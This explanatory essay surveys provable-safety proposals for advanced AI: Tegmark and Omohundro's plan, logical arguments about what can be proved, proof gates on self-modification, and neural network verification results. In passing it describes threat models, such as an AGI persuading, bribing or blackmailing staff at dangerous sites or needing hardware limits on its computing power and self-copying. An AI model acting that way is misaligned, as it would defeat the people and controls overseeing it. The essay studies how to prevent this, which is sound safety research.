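Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy will not be neural networks, a prediction they call controversial. They think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. They attribute neural networks' success to how well they learn, and think that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. An AI would either write that software directly or extract it from a trained network. In the 2025 talk, Tegmark said that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discovered a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write it as code and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

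The analogy holds only if the knowledge can be written down. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that machine-learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program, so there is little evidence yet that conventional code can match them. They also acknowledge that an AI may need to be at least as capable as AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late.

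Omohundro was more flexible in the comments on a 2024 post he wrote with Ben Goldhaber, also called *Provably Safe AI*. He accepted that an AI might produce a program, a control policy or a "simple network", as long as it also proved that its product met the safety requirements. He wrote that an AI that couldn't do this had "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting." Another commenter thought this requirement would be cripplingly uncompetitive if it applied to every potentially dangerous use. The Airlock avoids part of that disadvantage by leaving the neural network in place and requiring proofs only of its actions. It works best for actions whose effects are easy to model, such as payments.

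### What to protect first

Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. They would then move on to the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those factories, partly because controlling chips would let people limit how fast frontier AI advances. They want hardware to enforce the rules at dangerous sites because an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the staff.

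Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the objection that nobody can yet formalise "don't harm humans", and respond that other requirements are quite easy to specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. As evidence of how poor security has been, they report that for 15 years the code preventing unauthorised launches of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. This example partly counts against them, because even a perfectly verified lock would have accepted eight zeros from anyone as valid credentials.

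The 2024 post divides the programme into 14 projects. Some would build shared tools, such as libraries of reusable specifications and translators between formal languages, so that a programmer working in one language could use theorems proved in another. Others would formalise mechanical engineering, or produce tamper-evident sensors and secure memory. Small demonstration networks would show that a fully verified camera or communication system is possible. Goldhaber and Omohundro advised preparing for future AI tools rather than building much with existing ones, since work that took a software team a year might soon take an afternoon. They also expected governments to act only after a disaster, and wanted detailed plans ready by then. In their optimistic scenario, an AI model released in 2025 would soon replace the world's insecure software with verified versions. This did not happen on that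 schedule.

One project was a mechanical lock that could be proven impossible to pick. Ordinary locks are vulnerable because the same parts sense the key's shape and test whether it is right, so a lockpicker can work out the correct shape by feel. Omohundro suggested separating the two functions so that no information about the correct key would be accessible from outside the lock.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who supports verification but doubts that it can work so broadly, called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it. Goldhaber put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. For Goldhaber to win, there must be a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock must then survive expert attempts to pick it during 2027. Goldhaber later wrote that his probability had fallen below 10%, close to the one-in-eleven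 chance at which the bet breaks even, because no relevant physical project had started in six months. Losing for this reason would be evidence that even a small, cheap and well-publicised part of the programme struggled to find builders, but little evidence about whether such a lock is possible. Omohundro declined to bet, saying he was arguing that the projects should happen, not that they would.

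### Infrastructure before minds

Much of Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper is about securing the machines that an AI might use or attack. But they also describe "proof-carrying AGI", which would require a proof about the AI's own behaviour. They say that an organisation that wants its AGI never to lie or invent bioweapons should run only versions that provably obey those requirements.

When asked in 2024 whether he thought he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, Omohundro replied that he was focused on "making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks." He listed software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that does not leak signals, and social mechanisms that nobody can manipulate. For each one, designers would specify a class of adversaries and prove that none of them could break a stated safety condition.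 Secure hardware would then let people firmly limit an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself.

This aim is more achievable than proving an AI benevolent, and the verified helicopter software is some evidence for that, but the aim also leaves more dangers untouched. A commenter on the 2024 post objected that proving voting systems correct would do nothing about AI-designed bioweapons and could not replace a pause in AI development. Omohundro answered that the modest goals were only a first stage, because nobody can rely on a contract enforced by hardware that an attacker can break. He said a pause would be great if it were possible, and that people should use the extra time to develop provable safety. The 2023 paper's title makes a stronger claim, that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. The paper's argument for this claim begins with a theorem of Gödel's.

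## Do theorems of logic show that safety can or cannot be proved?

Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 concerns first-order logic, the standard language for writing down mathematical axioms. It states that if a sentence is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, the sentence has a proof from those axioms. (Logicians call such a structure a "model" of the axioms, which is not the same thing as an engineer's model of a machine.) Tegmark and Omohundro use the theorem to argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI:

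1. Any statement that is true in all models has a proof.
2. Even the largest computers have a finite number of states.
3. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there is some way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and will exploit it if the AGI is malicious or a malicious person controls it.
5. People therefore need technology for which a safety proof exists.

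Omohundro repeated the argument in comments on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a critique posted on LessWrong. He wrote that if a safety property holds for a system, Gödel's theorem guarantees that the property has a formal proof.

### Safe systems without a usable proof

The third step does not follow from Gödel's completeness theorem alone. When a statement has no proof, the theorem guarantees only that it is false in some structure satisfying the axioms, so it may still be true of the machine that was actually built. Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorems of 1931 show that true statements can lack proofs. In any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list, some statement has neither a proof nor a disproof, and the system cannot prove its own consistency.

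Suppose a program checks every possible proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and opens a valve if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the valve stays shut forever. But ZFC cannot prove that the valve stays shut, because that would prove its own consistency. By the completeness theorem, there must then be a structure that satisfies ZFC and in which the valve opens. It opens there after a "number" of steps larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. No real machine ever gets that far, so the program is safe and an attacker has nothing to exploit, even though ZFC cannot prove the program safe.

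This example needs unlimited memory, which is why the second step of the argument matters. For a machine with a fixed amount of memory, a simple search settles whether it can ever reach a bad state. The search starts a list with the machine's initial state, adds every state the machine can reach in one step from a listed state on any input, and repeats until it finds nothing new. If a bad state appears, the path to it is the violation. If none appears, the finished list proves that the machine can never reach one, by the same kind of induction as for the spending limit: the initial state is on the list, every step from a listed state leads to a listed state, and no listed state is bad. So for a finite machine and a property of this kind, the third step is true as far as the description of the machine is accurate, but this follows from the machine being finite and doesn't depend on Gödel's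 theorem.

The list of possible states, however, can be impractically long. A device with 300 bits of memory can have 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. With 51 bytes, the number of states exceeds 10¹²², Omohundro's figure for the computing capacity of the visible universe.

Most useful proofs are far shorter because they describe the safe states by a rule, such as *s* ≤ 100, instead of listing them. A commenter on Dickson's post cited a 2023 verification of a circuit that divides double-precision numbers. The circuit has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and the proof took 7.5 hours of computing. Omohundro expects short proofs to be normal for well-designed systems. He argues that a decent programmer already has an argument in mind for why a program is correct, and that formalising an argument makes it only about four to ten times as long. This supports the proposal better than the argument from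 Gödel does, but it applies only to systems that somebody understands.

The outlook is worse for arbitrary machines. Deciding from a compact description whether a machine can reach a bad state is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If every safe machine had a proof of safety whose length grew only moderately with the length of its description, PSPACE would equal NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and hardly any complexity theorists expect that. Some safe machines therefore almost certainly have no proof of safety short enough for anyone to store or check.

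### Violations that nobody can find

The fourth step assumes that if a violation exists, a clever enough attacker may find it. If a lock opens for anyone who enters the right 256-bit key, a stranger could guess the key. An exhaustive search of the lock's states would therefore report a violation, and nobody can prove that strangers never get in. But if the key is random, each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, even if a superintelligence is guessing.

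A sensible specification would instead limit an attacker's chance of success for a given amount of work. Most modern cryptography has no unconditional proof that it meets even this specification. Omohundro explained in the 2024 comments that cryptographers add an axiom that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Proving this axiom would also prove P ≠ NP, which remains an open problem. He wrote that public-key cryptography, which includes digital signatures, rests on "much dicier assumptions". He pointed to information-theoretic cryptography as an alternative that needs no unproved assumptions but is less convenient.

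Provable contracts would rely heavily on signatures and cryptographic tokens. If these were of the usual kinds, the infrastructure that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would depend on security properties that have not been proved, although no violations are known.

### What the halting problem rules out

Critics of provable safety also cite theorems. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, *H*. We could then write a program *D* that takes the code of a program and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own code. *D* then runs forever if *H* outputs "stops", and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". When *D* is given its own code, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* is wrong.

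Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, illustrates the reasoning with a two-line program. The first line runs some other program, *P*, and the second does something unsafe. If *P* is harmless in itself, the two-line program does harm exactly when *P* stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

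Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works on every program, so it does not establish the conclusion of the paper CSER was answering, that nobody can show a superintelligent system to be safe. People can still prove things about particular programs, as they can prove Pythagoras' theorem although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that is sound but not complete, such as the one in a chip that runs only proof-carrying code.

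Omohundro similarly replied that "we don't need to verify general software" because designers can choose systems they are able to verify. His example is a program that searches for a solution to a hard logical formula. Nobody can say in general how long the search will take, but if the programmer adds a time limit and a safe action to fall back on, the program provably finishes in time.

The paper had anticipated the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs. It assumed that a superintelligence could run any program as a subroutine, so showing the AI to be safe would mean showing every program to be safe. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. That restriction would make AI agents less useful, since they are useful partly because they write and run new code. A better reply is that some safety properties hold whatever code the agent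 runs. The spending limit is one, because the check is outside the program making the requests. Fox (2024), a physicist, also disputed the paper's use of Rice's theorem, arguing that it cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being contained or moral.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Even if they are right, proving something about a system does not always require predicting its behaviour. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. One can simulate its motion moment by moment, or prove from the conservation of energy that it never moves further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point, where *E* is its energy and *k* the spring's stiffness. He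 accepts that nobody will predict an intelligent system's behaviour in detail, but thinks people can still prove that it stays within limits.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and an AGI as one that always matches or exceeds human capability. It proves that a safe system that people also assume to be safe cannot be an AGI in this sense, because there will be problems that a person can easily and provably solve but the system cannot.

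A variation on Turing's proof produces a question that a person can answer correctly but a safe AI cannot. Suppose a program asks the AI whether the program will run forever, stops if the AI answers yes, and otherwise keeps running. A yes would be false, so a safe AI never gives that answer, and the program runs forever. Anyone who trusts the AI can work this out, but if the AI said so, the program would stop. This is a good reason not to define AGI as success on every task a person can do, because an AI could fail that definition just by declining to answer a few contrived questions about itself, which would endanger nobody.

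### Every finite machine at once

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that the finite memory of real machines does not solve the problem these theorems pose. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can in principle decide whether any single, fixed, finite system is safe, but objects that the search can take too much computation. Chess, for example, has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, too many to work through, even though each has a correct answer. In the worst case, checking one fixed system is PSPACE-hard.

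For finite systems in general, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. So no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether the property holds on all finite configurations of hardware. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once.

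This is another limit on completeness, which Omohundro's proposal does not require. An engineer who wants to verify one design does not need a method that works for every design. Even a claim about infinitely many configurations can have an easy proof. For example, the same few lines prove that the corrected spending-limit program is safe for every memory size that can hold the limit.

Gumbau Mezquita also shows that a system can evade any verifier that examines its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a correct criticism of testing, and it supports Omohundro. But Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. This argument leaves out proofs, which reason from the code and can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the induction for the spending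 limit did.

According to Gumbau Mezquita, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the word "unverifiability" in 2017 as a broad, informal term for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and intelligent agents. On this account, Yampolskiy was especially interested in the regress that arises because whatever verifies a system needs verifying too. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the regress never ends if AIs supervise other AIs, because only a general AI could audit a general AI.

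Omohundro's design ends the regress of verifiers with a short proof checker. Yampolskiy still has a point, since people accept the checker and its logic after inspecting them, without a further proof.

### Hard in the worst case

In a weaker kind of impossibility result, a method exists but may be too slow. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, summarises ongoing work on "semantic self-verification", the problem of deciding whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning under a set of constraints. Young proves that even a highly simplified version is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and as hard as any other problem in NP. The proof represents true-or-false variables as terms with two possible meanings, and the task is to find a consistent interpretation.

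Young concludes that any system making such judgements quickly must be using heuristics and leaving some cases unverified. This does not follow for every case that arises in practice. SAT solvers routinely solve large instances of an NP-complete problem, and although heuristics guide their search, the answers they return are correct. Young's remedy is to impose physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does, which is close to the remedy in the 2023 proposal.

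In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from Rice's theorem and reach a conclusion that they say reinforces Tegmark and Omohundro's. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy a given "judge" function, which approves or rejects each output. They would therefore build AI only from parts with proved properties, using operations that preserve those properties. A finite set of such parts can be combined into infinitely many systems.

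Melo and colleagues particularly want AI systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of operations for each input. An agent that calls the network in a loop may run forever, so they suggest adding a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state. They argue that once a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable.

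That is true only if its inputs are limited too. A program could receive a number *n*, run another program *P* for *n* steps, and do harm if *P* has stopped by then. It always stops, but deciding whether it will do harm for some *n* means deciding whether *P* ever stops, which is the halting problem. The networks that Melo and colleagues discuss avoid this because their inputs have a fixed length of *L* bits, which leaves 2ᴸ cases to check. To keep the checking feasible, they suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, whereas a one-megabit memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. At a billion billion steps a second, 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks.

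Melo and colleagues' less demanding option is to run the judge on every output and replace any it rejects with a dummy output that it approves. The final output then always satisfies the judge, whatever the network does. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is then defining the judge.

### A gate on self-modification

Omohundro expected advanced AI to improve itself, and a proof about its current code may not apply once that code changes. One answer is to let the system replace its code only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new code meets the specification. The specification also requires the new code to keep this restriction. If the first version meets the specification and the checker accepts only proofs of true statements, then by induction every later version meets the specification too.

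The drawback is that the system will refuse some safe changes. For example, a faster algorithm might be correct but depend on an unproved mathematical conjecture. Gumbau Mezquita raises the same objection to proof-carrying code in general, arguing that the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker to accept.

The same paper contains a theorem about self-modification. If a procedure that rewrites systems turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. The theorem does not apply to a gate of the kind just described, because such a gate never lets a safe system become unsafe.

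Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if the system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though this limit costs it some capacity for self-improvement. The paper's main conclusion, that only narrow AI can have a lasting safety certificate, depends heavily on its definitions. Under those definitions, a system is narrow once it stops changing what it computes, even if it can do every job a person can.

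### The Löbian obstacle

The gate uses a logic that people chose, and the AI never has to judge whether that logic is reliable. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, studies a harder case, in which the AI itself decides whether to create a successor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same.

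Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that its action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee. It knows that the successor will take an action *b* only after proving in *T* that *b* is safe. The agent must therefore prove, also in *T*:

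For every action *b*, if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. For any statement φ, if *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* already proves φ. This follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "not φ" to the axioms. The enlarged system can now prove that *T* does not prove φ.
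3. This is the same as proving that *T* together with "not φ" is consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. If adding "not φ" to *T* leads to a contradiction, *T* proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only when it can already prove the statement. If the agent could prove the general guarantee, *T* would prove every action safe, including the harmful ones.

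The agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a stronger system can prove that some weaker ones are reliable. But then each generation can prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of self-improvement. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard describes the Löbian obstacle as this sequence of ever weaker theories.

Nik Weaver pointed out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that such an agent cannot affirm that even its current reasoning is sound. The obstacle is therefore not evidence that the successor would be more dangerous than the agent building it.

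The obstacle also matters less for Omohundro's plan than it might seem. People who rely on a proof assistant already take its axioms on trust. They can check a proof that a new system stays within its memory allowance, or shuts down when it should, without needing a theorem that everything the system proves is true. The obstacle would return if they let an AI use its own proofs to approve new proof checkers or logics.

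Researchers have found several ways around this obstacle. Weaver says that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves gave two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle.

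Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, drop the requirement of proof. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties over time. Under this approach, an agent can be confident in its successor but not certain of it.

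## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

None of these theorems rules out proofs about a particular neural network. A trained network is a fixed formula that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers using additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. Proving things about it is difficult because the formula is large and the properties that matter are hard to state.

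In neural network verification, a verifier receives a network *f*, a region *X* of inputs and a set *P* of acceptable outputs. It must either prove that *f*(*x*) is in *P* for every *x* in *X* or produce a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output is not in *P*.

### Local robustness

The most commonly checked property is local robustness. Suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photo as a stop sign. The region *X* contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the photo's by at most a small number ε, and *P* requires the score for "stop sign" to be higher than any other score. A proof then shows that no change within this limit can alter the label. This matters because attackers can fool ordinary classifiers with changes too small for a person to notice.

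However, local robustness is weak evidence that a network is honest or harmless. It means only that the network's answers stay the same when its input changes slightly, whether or not those answers are true. A classifier that labels everything a stop sign is perfectly robust, and so is a chatbot that tells the same lie however a user phrases the question. The proof also covers only inputs close to those chosen in advance, and a dangerous request may not resemble any of them.

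Some properties come a little closer to honesty. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test motivated partly by European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. One small network recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and another screens medical questions. For each sentence, the testers generated paraphrases and drew the smallest box around their numerical encodings. The verifier had to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning tool proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, although a point in a box need not correspond to any real sentence. Even a successful proof shows only that the network recognises the question, and the chatbot could still give a false answer.

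### Two units worked by hand

Many of these networks are built from ReLU units. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Consider a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method for bounding the output, tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. Since *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is sound but too loose, because one of the two units always outputs 0.

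Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact maximum. If *a* ≥ *b*, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. If *b* ≥ *a*, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1.

But splitting can double the number of cases for each unit whose input might be positive or negative, so *n* such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. A network with 300 units, which is tiny by modern standards, could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

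Linear bounds often avoid the need to split. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(*x*) never rises above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, which joins its two ends. Therefore

ReLU(*a* − *b*) ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 and ReLU(*b* − *a*) ≤ (*b* − *a* + 1)/2

When we add the two bounds, *a* and *b* cancel and leave exactly 1. Interval arithmetic replaced each unit with a pair of numbers and discarded how those numbers depended on the inputs. A linear bound is still a formula in the inputs, so opposing contributions can cancel.

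For a unit whose input lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, the upper line is *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). A verifier computes such bounds layer by layer to get a sound overapproximation, which is a set that includes every output the network can produce and perhaps some that it can't. If every output in this set is acceptable, then every output the network can produce is acceptable.

### Why no method is fast on every network

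In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding counterexamples for ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. It is as hard as any other problem in NP because a ReLU network can encode the true-or-false formulas that SAT solvers work on. VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification tools, includes 100 networks built this way.

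Each variable in the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. For the clause "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃", the network contains the unit ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₃). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values in between, the network also computes *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for every variable, which is 0 if *x* is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all these quantities 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such formula quickly, and hardly any complexity theorists think that is possible.

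For these networks, the linear upper bound on ReLU(2*x* − 1) is *x*, so linear bounds alone allow *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) to be 0 for any *x*, including ½. Setting every variable to ½ also makes every three-part clause count as satisfied. The bounds therefore can't rule out a solution to any formula of this kind, even a contradictory one.

The best current tools combine linear bounds with splitting, in a method called branch and bound:

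1. Compute linear bounds for the whole region, and stop if they prove the property.
2. Otherwise choose a unit whose input could have either sign, and split the region into a part where the input is at least 0 and a part where it is at most 0. Within each part the unit is exactly linear.
3. Compute new bounds for each part, discard the parts where the property is now proved, and split the others again.
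4. Stop when no parts are left, when some input turns out to be a counterexample, or when time runs out.

In the networks that encode formulas, splitting on the sign of 2*x* − 1 forces *x* to be 0 or 1, so each split sets one variable to true or false. In the worst case the verifier still goes through all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false for *n* variables. But four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these networks, which had up to 100 variables, with roughly 100 seconds for each.

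### From aircraft to photographs

The modern field grew out of an aviation problem. ACAS Xu advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and engineers built 45 small neural networks to issue its advice. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions. Katz and colleagues wrote a program called Reluplex to verify these networks. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs, and split a ReLU into its two linear cases only when necessary.

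ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well because its inputs have physical meanings. A region of its inputs can describe a whole type of encounter, such as a slow aircraft far away, whereas a region of pixel values describes only pictures that look almost the same. The acceptable instructions for each type of encounter are also clear.

The original 186 checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each, and three tools completed all of them. The winner, which often needed about two seconds per check, proved 139 of the properties and disproved the other 47.

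*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The main track had 16 sets of problems in 2025 and 24 in 2026, when 13 tools competed. The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In 2025 it was in a secondary track, for problems that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the main one, and in 2026 it moved to the main track.

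A tool called α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor, won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its two developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months.

The average hides large differences between problems. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven sets from Ladner and colleagues.

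| Task | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | about 30 seconds | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Recognising sensitive questions | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Images, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
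| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Images, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. The tool solved every problem for VGG-16 but only 62% of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Part of the reason is that different researchers proposed the two sets of problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer problems and left out those that a basic method could easily solve, while some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, gave the worst result. No tool proved any of their 45 robustness properties, though most of these were false.

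Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such classifier, for small images in ten categories, labelled 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove its label robust for 66%. For the same design trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%. Verification is also slow for these networks, with 5% of 60,000 checks across six of them still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

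Verifiers also make mistakes. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a test that hides counterexamples from the usual searches to catch unsound tools. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties. The competition accepts a claim of proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the team that proposed these problems had already removed those where a standard attack found one, so a false claim could go undetected. ACT also gave ten faulty answers on other problems, so the winner's 123 proofs are a safer measure of what is possible. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Proof-carrying code uses the same method to avoid relying on trust in the programmer.

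### How far this is from a frontier model

AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models. But GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, a 2025 model with public weights, has about a trillion. Kimi K2 therefore has over 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition. The vision transformer is the more relevant comparison because language models are also transformers.

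Transformers are hard to verify because of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different words. Attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, then applies exponentials and divides. Linear bounds fit these operations less tightly than they fit a ReLU, and the slack grows from layer to layer. To make verification manageable, the designers cut the competition's transformers to two or three layers and replaced one standard component.

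Researchers have obtained partial results for somewhat larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. The paper bounds the effect that any small change to a prompt's embeddings can have on the model's next token.

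Zhang and colleagues' guarantees cover only tiny changes, 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token by their own calibration, so the region around a prompt contains no other text that a user could type. Their guarantees for the whole model also depend on an error term that they estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety, a factor they chose by comparing borderline cases with the results of attacks. Attacks on 450 cases found no failure, which is good evidence but not a proof. They have a fully sound alternative for the error term, but it gives looser bounds.

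Proofs about the first layer need no such estimate, and they revealed a difference between two attention heads that tests on unaltered prompts had missed. Attention heads are components that determine which tokens the model attends to, and earlier researchers had identified both of these as detectors of repeated words. Under small changes to the embeddings, one provably kept its behaviour in all 60 test prompts and the other in only one.

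### Proofs built on an explanation

Verification tools have access to a network's weights but not to an explanation of why it works. Someone who understands the network might be able to write a much shorter proof, just as a programmer's informal argument for why a program is correct helps to verify it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to gain that understanding by reverse-engineering a trained network to find the algorithms it uses.

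Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Accuracy here means the share of lists for which the answer is right.

Suppose the lists have four entries and there are 64 possible numbers. Running the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy. If interpretability research shows that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a shorter proof can treat these two steps separately. Checking whether larger numbers always attract more attention, for instance, requires comparing only 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers. The resulting bound on accuracy is looser, because treating the steps separately means assuming that the worst errors in each happen together, even if no list causes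 both.

Shorter proofs of this kind therefore tend to give looser bounds, and a better explanation of the network improves this tradeoff. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens the proof, and that the tightness of the bound measures how faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on performance. It lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later work of the same kind.

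The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A real network follows any neat explanation only approximately, and the deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. If there are 10,000 deviations, each of size 0.001 and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum will typically be around 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a sum as large as 10. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. These would help estimate ordinary performance, but they give up the advantage Omohundro wanted from proof, since an adversary looks for the atypical case. A bound on average accuracy has a similar weakness, because a model proved to be right 99% of the time could do anything in the remaining 1%.

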